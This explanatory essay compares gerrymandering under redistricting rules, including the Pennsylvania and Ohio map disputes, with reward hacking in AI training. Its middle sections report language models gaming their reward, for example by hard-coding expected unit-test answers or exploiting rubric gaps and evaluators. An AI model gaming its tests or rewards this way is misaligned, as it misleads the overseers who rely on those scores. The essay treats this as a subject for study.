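# Meeting Every Listed Criterion While Defeating Its Purpose, in Redistricting and in AI Reward Design

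## District maps and AI rewards as lists of measurable criteria

People who cannot measure what they want often list things they can measure and require those instead. Such a list, together with the rule for combining its items, is a specification. Each item is a criterion, and a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim is a proxy. The real aim is the intended objective, whether or not anyone can measure it. American states use specifications to limit how electoral districts may be drawn, and AI developers use them to train language models. In both settings, an option can meet every criterion without serving the intended objective.

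Redistricting has a much longer record than the practice of training language models on written checklists. Congress first required House districts to be connected pieces of territory in 1842, and the maps, the votes and many of the court cases since then are public.

### How a state divides itself into districts

The US House of Representatives has 435 seats. After each census, held every ten years, the federal government divides them among the 50 states by population. Each state with more than one seat then draws as many districts as it has seats. Federal law requires each district to elect exactly one member, usually the candidate with the most votes. After the 2020 census, the average district had 761,169 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Apportionment and Redistricting Process for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2026). A complete division of a state into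 districts is called a plan, or map.

Mapmakers build plans out of small units, commonly precincts, which are the areas by which officials report election results. A precinct typically has a few hundred to a few thousand people, and most states have five to ten thousand precincts. *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019), a paper on generating plans by computer, describes a plan simply as an assignment of each unit to a district. Since past votes are available by precinct, mapmakers can add up the votes inside a proposed district and see how that district would have voted.

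In most states the legislature chooses the district map, so the people who choose it belong to parties with a stake in the result. Of the 44 states with more than one House seat, 33 left the job to their legislatures after the 2020 census and 11 gave it mainly to commissions. A legislature usually passes a plan like any other bill, and Levitt notes in *Who draws the lines?* that committees closely watched by party leaders often write the first draft. Elected officials may sit on the commissions in Hawaii, New Jersey and Virginia, while states such as Arizona, California and Michigan limit officials' direct role. Some states have a commission that only advises the legislature, or one that steps in when the legislature fails to pass a plan.

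State and federal rules limit how districts can be drawn. The strictest, known as "one person, one vote", comes from Supreme Court decisions since the 1960s and requires a state's congressional districts to have nearly equal populations. Duchin reports in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the mathematics of redistricting, that two districts in the same state now most often differ by one person or none in the census count.

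Contiguity means that a district is a single connected piece. Thirty-three states require it of congressional districts. Compactness refers to how regular a district's shape is. Twenty-nine states require it of congressional districts, but their laws often don't say how to measure it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting Criteria and Considerations* (2026). Until a map reaches court, people mostly judge compactness by eye.

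Where they do use a number, it is often the Polsby-Popper score, which takes its name from the two authors who popularised it in 1991. For a district with area A and perimeter P,

Polsby-Popper = 4πA / P²

The Polsby-Popper score is the district's area divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. A thin tendril or a ragged edge adds a lot of perimeter but little area, which lowers the score towards 0. Dozens of other scores exist, including the Reock score, which Duchin's *Compactness, by the numbers* defines as the share of the smallest enclosing circle that the district fills.

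Many states add their own criteria. Thirty require mapmakers to consider county, city or town lines, and twenty require them to preserve communities of interest, which are groups of residents who share a background or concerns. The federal Voting Rights Act also prohibits voting rules that deny or abridge the right to vote because of race. The plans that pass every threshold in force make up the feasible set, which is very large even under a strict reading of the rules. DeFord and colleagues put the number of valid plans for a state in the range of googols (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros).

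### Gerrymanders

A gerrymander is a district map drawn to give one party more seats, or safer ones, than its votes would otherwise bring. The word dates from 1812, when a cartoonist drew a winding Massachusetts state senate district as a salamander and opponents named it after Governor Elbridge Gerry. Mapmakers have also drawn lines to protect incumbents and to weaken the votes of racial minorities, but partisan gerrymandering is the main concern here.

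The basic techniques are packing and cracking. Packing concentrates a party's voters in a few districts, which the party wins by far more votes than it needs. Cracking spreads them thinly over many districts, where they fall short. Either way, many of their votes don't help win a seat. A mapmaker normally packs some of the other party's voters and cracks the rest.

In July 2025 President Trump urged Republican-led states to redraw their House maps in the middle of the decade, and California's Democrats responded with a new map of their own. More Southern states redrew their maps after the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts with large minority populations in April 2026. According to ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026), seven of the nine new maps favoured Republicans and two, in California and Utah, favoured Democrats.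 Democrats won the House in November 2026 with at least 257 seats, but Rakich found in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (2026) that Republicans still took several more seats than the 2024 maps would have given them, so their maps mostly had not backfired, contrary to what some Democrats argued. Federal courts offer little remedy because the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2019 that they cannot judge when a map is too partisan.

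### Nine precincts and two winners

A very small state is enough to show how a mapmaker can obey the rules and still choose the winner. Suppose it has nine precincts of equal population in a square grid, and each votes solidly for party A or party B:

```
B B A
A B B
A A A
```

A state has nine precincts in a three-by-three grid. Party A has five of them and party B has four. The state needs three districts of three precincts each. One mapmaker makes each row a district, and another makes each column a district.

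| Plan | First district | Second district | Third district | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | B, B, A: B wins | A, B, B: B wins | A, A, A: A wins | B 2, A 1 |
| Columns | B, A, A: A wins | B, B, A: B wins | A, B, A: A wins | A 2, B 1 |

Voters live in the same places and vote the same way under both plans. Every district has the same population and is one connected strip with area 3 and perimeter 8, which gives a Polsby-Popper score of 12π/64, or about 0.59. Any other shape score is also equal, because rotating the row districts a quarter turn produces the column districts. The mapmaker can therefore decide who wins by choosing rows or columns.

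The row plan packs and cracks party A. It puts three of A's precincts in the bottom row, where two would have won, and one in each of two districts that B carries. The column plan cracks party B, which wins the middle column but has only one precinct in each of the outer columns.

Tightening the shape rule would not help. The grid has ten contiguous plans with equal populations: the two above, and eight that combine one straight strip with two L-shaped districts. Six of the ten give A two seats, and four give B two seats. An L made of three squares has the same area (3) and perimeter (8) as a strip, so all ten plans have identical Polsby-Popper scores, and any threshold on that score must admit all of them or none. The Reock score separates strips from Ls, but each party wins one of the two plans made only of strips, and the eight plans with Ls also include wins for both parties.

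The row plan seems plainly the worse of the two, because it gives a majority of seats to the party with a minority of precincts. That is a judgment about votes, which none of the three rules covers. A state could add a criterion that covers them, but it would then have to decide what share of seats is fair and how to measure it.

Two real plans rarely tie on every score, but a mapmaker has little need for exact ties because a real state can be divided in vastly more ways than a small grid. Duchin counts 117 ways to divide a 4×4 grid into four equal contiguous districts and 451,206 ways to divide a 6×6 grid into six. When she wrote in 2021, no one had yet been able to count the ways to divide a 10×10 grid into ten.

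### How developers train a model on a reward

A language model takes in a prompt and produces a response. Its policy is its rule for choosing that response, and training changes the policy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, an evaluator gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. The developers repeat this over many prompts. At this stage, they can train the model toward what they want only through the reward.

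A good reward is easy to find for tasks that a program can check, such as by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code against unit tests, which are short checks that the code gives the right output for particular inputs. Medical advice and essays are much harder to score. People's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness have no simple definition a program could apply. Developers therefore train on a proxy reward built from human ratings, another AI model's judgments or automatic checks.

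*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines the problem formally. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of response y to prompt x, which nobody observes, and let r̃(x, y) be the proxy reward. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks any two responses differently from r\*, that is, differently from how the developers would rank them if they could see everything. A proxy can therefore be misspecified even if it is accurate on average and rarely wrong.

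One natural response is to measure more things. A list of criteria makes explicit what a single overall score can hide, so an expert can say which parts matter. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that a list cover several dimensions of quality, such as factual accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and give the important ones more weight. It also recommends separate items for common errors, and says each item should be simple enough to check on its own. Such a weighted checklist is called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that another model, the verifier, usually decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted results are added up into one reward. Rubrics have much the same appeal as a state legislature's districting rules, because nobody knows how to check directly for a good answer or a fair map, but people can check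 the parts. But the list may be incomplete or wrong, and, as *RubricCraft* (2026) puts it, once the rubric is the reward, its defects become the target of the policy, which is the model being trained.

The resulting failure is usually called reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while the model moves away from the intended objective. In one well-known case, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells, an agent in a racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Language models have likewise hard-coded the expected answers to unit tests instead of solving the general problem. The definition does not require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. Circling earned the racing agent more points than racing did, so training reinforced it.

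The term is also narrower than "imperfect reward". Nearly every proxy is imperfect, and training on one can still improve a model. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy worsens expected performance on the true objective. They also explain that hacking becomes possible when the evaluator gives the same score to options that differ in ways people care about. This happens in the nine-precinct state, where the row plan and the column plan earn equal marks for shape. Similarly, a weak evaluator may give equal reward to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

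### Goodhart's law

Both failures fit a pattern that the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start relying on it to control the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scorers also picks those with errors most in their favor, and they turn out less good than they looked. In the extremal variant, optimization leads to unusual cases where the previously observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, somebody changes the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal,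 like a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them. In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own aims exploits the proxy, knowing that the regulator relies on it.

Gerrymandering fits the adversarial case most naturally. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model has the same form as a districting rule, since a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly permits every state of the world in which some metric clears a threshold. A mapmaker serving a political party then chooses among the permitted options. Reward hacking is harder to classify. Error in the reward and unfamiliar responses can explain much of it without a second agent, though a model that can reason about its evaluator may come closer to the adversarial case. Manheim and Garrabrant also expect these effects to matter more as the optimizer grows more powerful, which applies to mapping software as well as to AI.

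Their analysis uses a single metric and addresses multiple metrics only in a footnote, which states that they follow similar dynamics. This leaves open the main questions for anyone writing a list of criteria: how much freedom remains after a plan or an answer has met every criterion, what someone can do with that freedom, and whether some combinations of criteria are hard to satisfy in bad faith even when each one alone is easy. It is also uncertain how far experience with maps applies to rewards, because a mapmaker usually knows which party is supposed to win before drawing the map, while a training algorithm only optimises for a higher score.

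## Why population, contiguity and compactness rules leave room for a partisan map

Population, contiguity and compactness rules eliminate a great many plans. The 4×4 grid has 117 contiguous plans, but it would have 2,627,625 if districts could consist of scattered pieces. On the 6×6 grid, fewer than one equal-population plan in a quadrillion is contiguous. But the number of contiguous plans grows so quickly with the size of the map that a real state still has an enormous number of feasible plans.

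A mapmaker needs only one good plan from this set. Altman's *Modeling the Effect of Mandatory District Compactness on Partisan Gerrymanders*, a set of computer simulations from the 1990s, treats the job as a search for a maximum. Let F be the feasible set and s(x) the number of seats that plan x gives the mapmaker's party. A new rule replaces F with a smaller set F′, and

max s(x) over F′ ≤ max s(x) over F

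The rule can therefore never help the mapmaker, and it will hurt if it is strict enough. But Altman points out that the same is true of practically any restriction, so the inequality is no argument for compactness in particular. A rule lowers the number of seats the party can win only if it removes every plan that gives the party the most seats.

None of the three rules measures partisan advantage. They depend only on where people live and where the lines run, so the same plans would pass if every voter in the state switched parties. A gerrymander fails these rules only if its districts also have unequal populations, disconnected pieces or odd shapes.

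### A theorem about a closely divided state

*Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2017) works out, for a simple model, how much a party can gain when its districts must have perfect shapes. The model places 2n voters at different points on a circle, and each voter chooses party A or party B by an independent coin flip. Party A's mapmaker sees all the votes and then cuts the circle into two arcs with exactly n voters each. Both districts are therefore contiguous and equal in population.

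The circle can represent an ordinary map. If n voters are placed anywhere in the plane, and another is placed directly opposite each one at the same distance from a common centre, then any straight line through the centre that touches no voter leaves n voters on each side. Each such line corresponds to one way of cutting the circle into arcs. Alexeev and Mixon also prove that cutting a round state along a diameter gives the best possible score on three kinds of shape measure at once: the length of the longer perimeter, how well each district fills its convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains it), and how closely each district's area is concentrated around its centre. Every such plan is therefore as compact as possible on those measures, so a stricter threshold would not rule out the partisan ones.

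As the number of voters grows, party A's average share of the districts approaches

3/4 − 1/(2(1 + e^π)) ≈ 0.73

If the line were drawn at random, each party would win half the districts on average. The mapmaker's choice of line accounts for the other 23 percentage points.

The easy half of the proof covers the case where party A has a majority of all the votes (with one to spare if n is even, to avoid tied districts). Any line through the centre divides the voters into two districts. If the first has more A voters than the second, the line can be rotated past one pair of opposite voters at a time. Each step swaps one voter from each district, so the difference between the districts' A votes changes by at most two. After half a turn the districts have changed places and the difference has the opposite sign, so at some point it must have been −1, 0 or 1. There the line splits A's voters as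 evenly as possible, and since A has a majority overall, it has a majority in both districts. With ten voters, six of them for A, some line puts three of the six on each side, and A wins both districts by three votes to two. If voters in a large state choose by coin flip, A has the required majority about half the time.

In the other half of cases A cannot win both districts, so its mapmaker looks for a line that gives A a majority on one side. This fails only if A lacks a majority in every half of the circle. Alexeev and Mixon treat the running count of votes around the circle as a random walk. With many voters the walk approaches Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Using known formulas for the highest and lowest points of such a path, they find that the mapmaker fails with probability 1/(1 + e^π), or in about 4% of all cases. Party A thus wins two districts about 50% of the time,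 one about 46% and none about 4%, for an average of 1.46 of the two districts.

Those assumptions help the mapmaker in some ways, since real mapmakers have to predict votes and real voters tend to live near people who vote as they do. The model also has only two districts. But a real example from Alexeev and Mixon suggests the effect isn't confined to the model. They used the 2016 presidential vote in Wisconsin, where Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton by 22,748 votes out of about 2.8 million, and divided the state into eight districts by repeatedly splitting regions in two with straight lines. One choice of lines gave Republicans a majority in all eight districts, and another gave Democrats a majority in seven, the most they could win after losing the statewide vote.

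### How strict a compactness rule has to be

Real compactness rules are much looser than a requirement to cut along a diameter. Altman listed every possible plan for some very small grids and found that most scored far below the best one and fell within a narrow range. A threshold in the middle of that range may barely limit gerrymandering. A threshold near the top would exclude nearly every plan, so even mapmakers with no partisan aim might struggle to draw one that passes.

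The right threshold also changes from map to map. On Altman's scale for perimeters, a score of 0.5 put a plan in the bottom tenth for a 2×4 grid with two districts, but in the top tenth for a 3×4 grid with four. A legislature that copied its threshold from another state could easily get a rule that has no effect or one that no plan could meet.

Altman's grids were artificial, and his simulations did not require contiguity. Borodin, Lev and colleagues (2022), in *Little House (Seat) on the Prairie*, used real precincts and presidential votes from Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Wisconsin. Their program starts from a plan, merges two neighbouring districts and divides them again at random. It repeats this many times, generally moving towards plans that do better on a chosen goal but sometimes accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Every plan must be contiguous, with each district's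 population within 0.5% of the average.

To measure the trade-off between compactness and partisan advantage, the researchers fixed the number of districts a party had to win and searched for the most compact plan that met that number. They then repeated the search with other numbers. The program cannot guarantee that it has found the most compact plan, so a mapmaker might be able to draw a more compact one that wins the party just as many districts.

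Stricter shape requirements reduced the number of seats each party could win, but only once the required score rose well above the scores of plans in use. In Pennsylvania, the plan in force from 2011 had an average Polsby-Popper score of 0.16, its 2018 replacement scored 0.32, and the most compact plan the program found scored 0.44. In North Carolina, where Trump won 49.8% of the 2016 vote and Clinton 46.2%, Borodin and colleagues drew a plan with Republican majorities in all 13 districts. It was more compact than the existing plan, under which Republicans held 10 seats. They also drew a tidy-looking plan for the same state with nine Democratic districts.

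Even under the strictest requirements, Republicans could win a larger share of seats than of votes in all three states, while Democrats sometimes could not win a share of seats that matched their share of votes. Averaged over all levels of strictness, the Republican advantage in what a gerrymander could achieve was about 10 percentage points of the seats in Pennsylvania and North Carolina and 4 points in Wisconsin. Democrats had a small edge within narrow ranges of strictness in North Carolina and Wisconsin.

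### Competing shape scores

The dozens of proposed shape scores broadly agree about extreme cases but disagree about closer ones. In Borodin and colleagues' comparison for Pennsylvania, four plans designed for compactness all scored much better than the 2011 plan on every measure. But a plan published on Dave's Redistricting App, a public mapping tool, had a higher average Polsby-Popper score than a compact plan by the news site FiveThirtyEight, 0.40 to 0.34. FiveThirtyEight's plan scored higher on the share of the convex hull that districts fill, 0.87 to 0.82. If the law requires compact districts without naming a score, each side in a dispute can choose the score that favors its plan.

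Some compactness scores are also harder to use as a check. Altman tested one that divides a district's area by the area of the smallest box around it. His search programs often got stuck on plans that scored far below the best, because small changes to the lines rarely improved the score. Scores based on perimeter, or on how far residents live from the district's centre, responded better to small changes. The best possible score for a real state is usually unknown, so a court using the box measure would find it hard to tell how close a party's plan came to it. Altman concluded that this would give gerrymanderers more leeway.

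### Clustered voters and neutral plans that tilt

Adopting the most compact plan would remove the mapmaker's discretion, but that plan's results could still favour one party, even though nobody had looked at votes when drawing it.

Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each, and two parties have 250 supporters each. One district is a city, which the urban party wins by 90 to 10. The party's other 160 supporters are spread evenly across the remaining four districts, and it loses each of them by 40 to 60. The rural party wins four of the five seats with half the votes. The urban party's voters are packed and cracked because of where they live, in the same pattern a hostile mapmaker would want.

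American voters live in roughly this pattern. Borodin and colleagues found that in 2016, denser precincts voted more Democratic in all three states they studied, with rank correlations from 0.57 in Wisconsin to 0.80 in North Carolina. They then examined plans designed only for compactness, using several shape measures, and calculated how many seats each party would win as its vote share ranged from 40% to 60%. Every plan gave Republicans more than a proportional share of seats, with an average excess of about 10 percentage points in Pennsylvania.

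The compact plans were still fairer by this measure than the plans adopted in 2011. North Carolina's 2011 plan, with an excess of 17 points, was more than twice as tilted as any of the compact plans. But the fairest plans were not especially compact. When Borodin and colleagues searched directly for proportional results, they found nearly proportional plans in every state. In Pennsylvania, keeping the average departure from proportionality below 2 points meant accepting a Polsby-Popper score of 0.26. A state that set its threshold at 0.30 would have excluded that plan and admitted several that favoured Republicans. Alexeev and Mixon's *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that sometimes only bizarrely shaped districts can keep the two parties' wasted votes close to equal.

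Clustering can help a small party, which needs to be concentrated to win anywhere. On a 20×20 grid with eight districts, Altman found that a party with a quarter of the population, scattered block by block, won an average of only 0.04 seats. A party with only 18%, living in two large clusters, averaged 1.38 seats and tended to win more under more compact plans. Clustering hurts a party with about half the vote, because it wins a few districts by huge margins when it could have won many narrowly.

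A compactness rule can also have opposite effects depending on who draws the lines. In one of Altman's settings, the smaller party had 40% of the population in many small clusters. When a program drew the plans without regard to party, more compact plans gave that party slightly more seats (a correlation of 0.15). He then had each party draw the most compact plan that won it as many seats as possible. The correlation became −0.63, because the larger party could make its gerrymanders much more compact than the smaller party could. A court that treated odd shapes as a warning sign would mostly have flagged the smaller party's gerrymanders.

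### Pennsylvania in 2018

Pennsylvania had all of these problems. According to WHYY's *Wolf administration rejects GOP congressional map proposal*, Republicans won 13 of the state's 18 House seats in each of the three elections after the 2011 redistricting, although more voters were registered as Democrats. The League of Women Voters and a group of voters sued. On 22 January 2018, the state's supreme court struck down the 2011 plan under a clause in the state constitution that requires elections to be "free and equal".

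The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the state's old districting plan because of its partisan effect and gave the legislature until 9 February to send the governor a replacement. *League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania v. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2018) lists what any replacement needed: districts of "compact and contiguous territory", populations "as nearly equal … as practicable", and no divided county, city, town, borough, township or ward unless equal population requires it. The list did not mention parties or votes.

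The court's full opinion, issued on 7 February, described these neutral criteria as a "floor" of protection against the dilution of a person's vote (quoted in MGGG, 2022). If the criteria are only a floor, a plan can meet all of them and still be unconstitutional.

On the day of the deadline, House Speaker Mike Turzai and Senate President Pro Tempore Joe Scarnati, both Republicans, sent Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, a plan that neither chamber had voted on. Turzai and Scarnati (2018) reported in *Brief of Legislative Respondents in Support of Proposed Remedial Map* that the plan split 15 counties and 17 municipalities, compared with 28 and 68 under the 2011 plan. Every district was within one person of the required population.

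Wolf rejected it four days later as another partisan gerrymander. He had hired the mathematician Moon Duchin, then at Tufts University, to assess possible replacements, and on 15 February he submitted her analysis and his own plan to the court. In *Statement of Respondent Thomas W. Wolf*, Wolf (2018) notes that Duchin did not help draw his plan and had developed her tests before receiving it.

Duchin (2018), in *Outlier analysis for Pennsylvania congressional redistricting*, agreed that the leaders' plan was more compact than the 2011 plan and split fewer counties and municipalities. Duchin then applied the votes from two close US Senate races, and a weighted average of the two, to each plan's districts. Republicans had won those races by 51% to 49% in 2010 and by 50.7% to 49.3% in 2016.

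| Plan | Counties split | Democratic districts, 2010 votes | Democratic districts, 2016 votes | Democratic districts, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 plan | 28 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Turzai-Scarnati plan | 15 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Governor's plan | 16 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The legislative leaders had cut the number of split counties almost in half without giving up a seat by this count. Their plan split slightly fewer counties than the governor's, so a judge who ranked the two by split counties alone would have chosen the leaders' plan.

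Half of the 18 seats would be nine, so Democrats did worse than their share of the vote under the governor's plan too. Duchin expected this because she thought where people live would probably tilt even a neutral Pennsylvania plan towards Republicans. To test whether geography could explain a result as low as four or five seats, a program started from the leaders' plan and repeatedly moved one precinct across a district line. It kept a change only if the districts stayed contiguous and at least as compact, split the counties no more than before, and had populations within 1% of the target, which Duchin judged close enough for a mapmaker to even out later. Of more than three billion plans made this way, fewer than one in 2 million was more skewed towards Republicans than the leaders' plan. (Wolf's statement gives the figure as one in 3.4 million.) Using a theorem about random walks of this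 kind, Duchin put the chance of such a skew without partisan intent below 0.1%.

The figure depends on which plans count as comparable. It comes from runs that constrained both county splits and compactness, and it measures skew by the gap between the average and the median district's Democratic share. When Duchin left out the limit on county splits, between 1% and 3% of the plans were more skewed than the leaders' under two of the three sets of votes. That is still unusual, but much less damning. When skew was measured by wasted votes instead, the governor's plan tilted mildly towards Democrats in the same looser comparison. Duchin thought the runs with the county limit were more reliable, partly because a walk through a smaller set of plans is likely to explore it faster.

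The challengers' experts reached much the same conclusion about the leaders' plan. The political scientist Jowei Chen had generated 500 plans using only the neutral criteria, and their most common result was nine seats for each party. According to the League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania's *Petitioners' Brief in Support of Proposed Remedial Plans* (2018), the leaders' plan would give Republicans 12 seats based on votes from 2008 to 2010, a result that none of the 500 plans produced. It would give them 11 seats based on votes from 2012 to 2016, which happened in 0.6% of the 500.

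The two sides disagreed about whether the plan was compact. Turzai and Scarnati wrote that its scores fell well within the range of Chen's 500 plans. The League replied that the leaders had not used Chen's method to calculate the scores, and that under his method their plan had a lower Polsby-Popper score (0.28) than all 500 plans and a lower Reock score than 498 of them. The court's order required compact districts but set no minimum score, so it could not settle the disagreement. If the League was right, the leaders had given up some compactness to keep municipalities whole, and their plan was better than the 2011 map but not especially good on every criterion.

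### The legislators' case

The leaders had a serious case if the plan was judged only by the listed criteria. In a letter in Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Turzai, Scarnati Issue Response to Governor's State Congressional Map Rejection* (2018), they wrote that their plan met the court's criteria and that the supposed signs of packing and cracking were facts of geography. Dense areas have to form small districts when every district needs 705,688 people. Wolf had objected to joining the city of Erie with rural areas, but Erie lies on a lake and the counties around it are rural. Senate Majority Leader Jake Corman told WHYY that the Republican advantage was a side effect of Democrats living mainly in cities, and that no court had made competitiveness a standard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported the leaders' complaint that Wolf was applying standards outside the court's order.

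Pennsylvania House Republicans also accused Governor Wolf of drawing a partisan map, as he had accused them. In *Governor's Blatantly Partisan Map Fails to Meet Court Criteria for Redistricting* (2018), they argued that his plan would eliminate the state's only district with a Black majority, and that Duchin had undercounted the municipalities the plan split. They added that, based on the votes from his 2014 election, Wolf would have carried 11 of the 18 districts in his plan and nine in theirs.

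The last comparison helps the leaders less than it seems to, because Wolf won in 2014 with about 55% of the vote and would still have carried only half of the districts in their plan. Mike Johnson, the data director of a Pennsylvania labour federation, estimated in PoliticsPA that Trump, who won the state by less than one percentage point in 2016, carried 12 districts under the 2011 lines and would have carried 12 under the new ones. Johnson's averages of the statewide races in 2014 and 2016 supported the leaders' case better, with nine districts leaning towards each party, although Wolf's large win pulls those averages towards Democrats. The number of seats a plan gives a party depends on the election used to test it, but the gap between the two plans appears in both the Senate votes and the governor's race.

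The leaders' complaint about the deadline was partly fair, because they had the court's reasoning for only two days and Pennsylvania's constitution requires each chamber to consider a bill on three separate days. Wolf answered that the criteria had been available since 22 January and that the legislature knew how to move faster. The leaders also said they had kept 68.8% of residents in their existing districts to avoid confusing voters, and had avoided putting sitting members of Congress who were running again in the same district. Wolf's reply to this, that keeping most of a gerrymander also tends to keep its effects, seems stronger.

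On 19 February the court adopted its own plan, over three dissents. The plan split 13 counties and kept district populations within one person of each other, and the court considered it at least comparable in compactness to every plan the parties had submitted. Borodin and colleagues later found that the court's plan favoured Republicans less than the plans they studied that were drawn with compactness as the only aim, although it was less compact by almost every measure.

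### The maps of 2025 and 2026

Pennsylvania's leaders had to produce a map that looked better than the old one, but in Texas and California, the two largest states to redraw their maps in the middle of this decade, neither party had to satisfy a state compactness rule. Texas has no such rule for congressional districts, and in August 2025 its Republican legislators passed a map meant to gain up to five seats beyond the 25 of 38 their party had won in 2024. California Democrats responded with a map meant to gain up to five seats beyond their 43 of 52. California's constitution requires mapmakers to "encourage geographical compactness", but the constitutional amendment that voters approved in November 2025 put the new map into force regardless of the usual districting rules.

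Courts kept a new Republican map out of Missouri's November 2026 election. In September, court orders required the state to use its 2022 map, but a federal appeals court then directed it to switch to the new one. On 25 September, the US Supreme Court blocked that directive in an unsigned order with no noted dissents. ABC News' *Supreme Court shuts down Missouri redistricting saga in final rebuff to GOP* (2026) reported that some people were already voting and that the order in effect preserved the status quo. The article mentioned no finding about the shape of the districts, so the order is not evidence that a compactness rule stopped a gerrymander.

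## How a map passes a numerical test by landing just inside the threshold

Unlike rules on population, contiguity and compactness, one rule in Ohio's constitution takes votes into account. In November 2015, 71% of the state's voters approved an amendment on how to draw districts for the state legislature (99 House seats and 33 Senate seats). According to Court News Ohio's *New Ohio Legislative District Maps Unconstitutional*, a commission now draws the plan and must "attempt" to meet three standards. It may not draw a plan primarily to favour or disfavour a party. The share of districts whose voters favour each party must "correspond closely" to voters' statewide preferences, based on statewide partisan elections over the past ten years. Districts must also be compact.

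In those elections about 54% of voters chose Republicans and 46% chose Democrats, so a proportional House plan would have about 54 Republican districts and 45 Democratic ones. To check a plan, the commission added up past votes inside each proposed district, assigned the district to the party with more votes, and counted each party's districts.

Let dᵢ be the Democratic share of the vote in district i. The commission's count of Democratic districts was

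N(0) = the number of districts with dᵢ > 50%

Now suppose that voters in every district move s percentage points towards the Republicans. Democrats then carry

N(s) = the number of districts with dᵢ > 50% + s

The commission's test covers only N(0), but an election's result depends on N(s), where s is that year's swing. Two plans can have the same N(0) and very different values of N(1) or N(2). A district that is 50.1% Democratic adds as much to N(0) as one that is 80% Democratic, but a small swing away from the Democrats removes the 50.1% district from the count.

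### Twelve districts between 50% and 51%

The commission had five Republican members and two Democrats. Its first plan, from September 2021, favoured Republicans in 62 House districts and 23 Senate districts, or 64.4% of the total. The Republican members argued that this matched voters' preferences closely enough because their party had won 13 of the last 16 statewide elections, or 81%, so any share between 54% and 81% would be acceptable. The state's supreme court held that voters' preferences should be measured by votes rather than by elections won. It rejected the plan by 4–3 on 12 January 2022 and gave the commission ten days to adopt another.

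Ray DiRossi and Blake Springhetti, who worked for the House and Senate Republican caucuses, drew the replacement. They started from the rejected plan and turned five House districts and three Senate districts from Republican-leaning to Democratic-leaning. The commission counted 57 Republican-leaning and 42 Democratic-leaning House districts in the new plan and adopted it by a vote of five to two.

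The Supreme Court of Ohio's *League of Women Voters of Ohio v. Ohio Redistricting Comm.* (2022) reports that the Democratic vote share was between 50% and 51% in 12 of the 42 Democratic districts, and below 50.5% in nine of those. The closest Republican district had a Republican share of 52.6%. When a Democratic commissioner asked about this pattern, DiRossi said that once the Republican share of a district fell below 50% and everything else balanced, "I would move on to another district."

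A one-point swing towards the Republicans would give them all 12 close districts and a House majority of 69 to 30. The same swing towards the Democrats would gain them no seats, because they would need more than 2.6 points to win even the weakest Republican district. The new plan had five fewer Republican districts on paper, but if Republicans won just half of the close districts, they would have 63 seats, one more than the first plan was expected to give them.

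DiRossi's method would produce a cluster of narrow districts even if its user had no partisan aim. He said changing a single district took hours, the deadline was short, and pushing a district from 50.1% to 54% would not have improved the count. The court nevertheless found evidence of a partisan purpose. The drafters had started from a plan the court had already thrown out and changed as little as they could. Republican commissioners had also refused, without explanation, to reassign two House districts between Senate districts in Hamilton County. That change would have created another Democratic-leaning Senate seat, and the court saw no other constitutional problem with it. Without it, the plan had 20 Republican Senate districts, exactly the number of senators needed to override a governor's veto. On 7 February the court rejected the plan, again by 4–3, for violating both the proportionality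 standard and the ban on favouring a party.

### The case for counting them

Justices Sharon Kennedy and Patrick DeWine argued in dissent that the commission had followed the text. The constitution refers to districts that "favor" a party without specifying a margin, they reasoned, so a district with a slight Democratic majority favors Democrats. Justice Patrick Fischer made the same point in a separate dissent, noting that "favor" is not qualified by "substantially". This reading of the word is hard to fault, but it would also approve a plan in which Democrats led all 45 of their districts by a handful of votes. They could then lose all 45 in a tiny shift, so the plan would hardly reflect voters' preferences.

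Kennedy and DeWine also argued that geography left few alternatives. Michael Barber, a political scientist who testified for the defence, sorted Ohio's 88 counties into three groups:

| Counties | House districts, roughly | Democratic districts needed for a total of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 solidly Republican counties | a third of the 99 | 0 |
| 17 Republican counties with a Democratic town or small city | 26 | 5, the most possible under the rules on splitting towns |
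| 6 large urban counties, about 60% Democratic | 41 | 40 |

To reach 45, a mapmaker would have to make Democrats the majority in nearly every urban district, although about 40% of the voters there are Republicans. Spreading Democratic voters over that many districts produces thin margins.

Barber's figures explain the narrow Democratic districts better than they explain the lack of narrow Republican ones. DiRossi gave a simpler reason for that lack, which was that the staff had looked for districts around 53% Republican and made them narrowly Democratic, so none were left. He also said it made no sense to him that cutting a district from 53% Republican to 48% could make it easier for a Republican to win. He was right about each district taken alone, but the Republican advantage came from the whole set, in which Democrats held every seat that a small swing could change.

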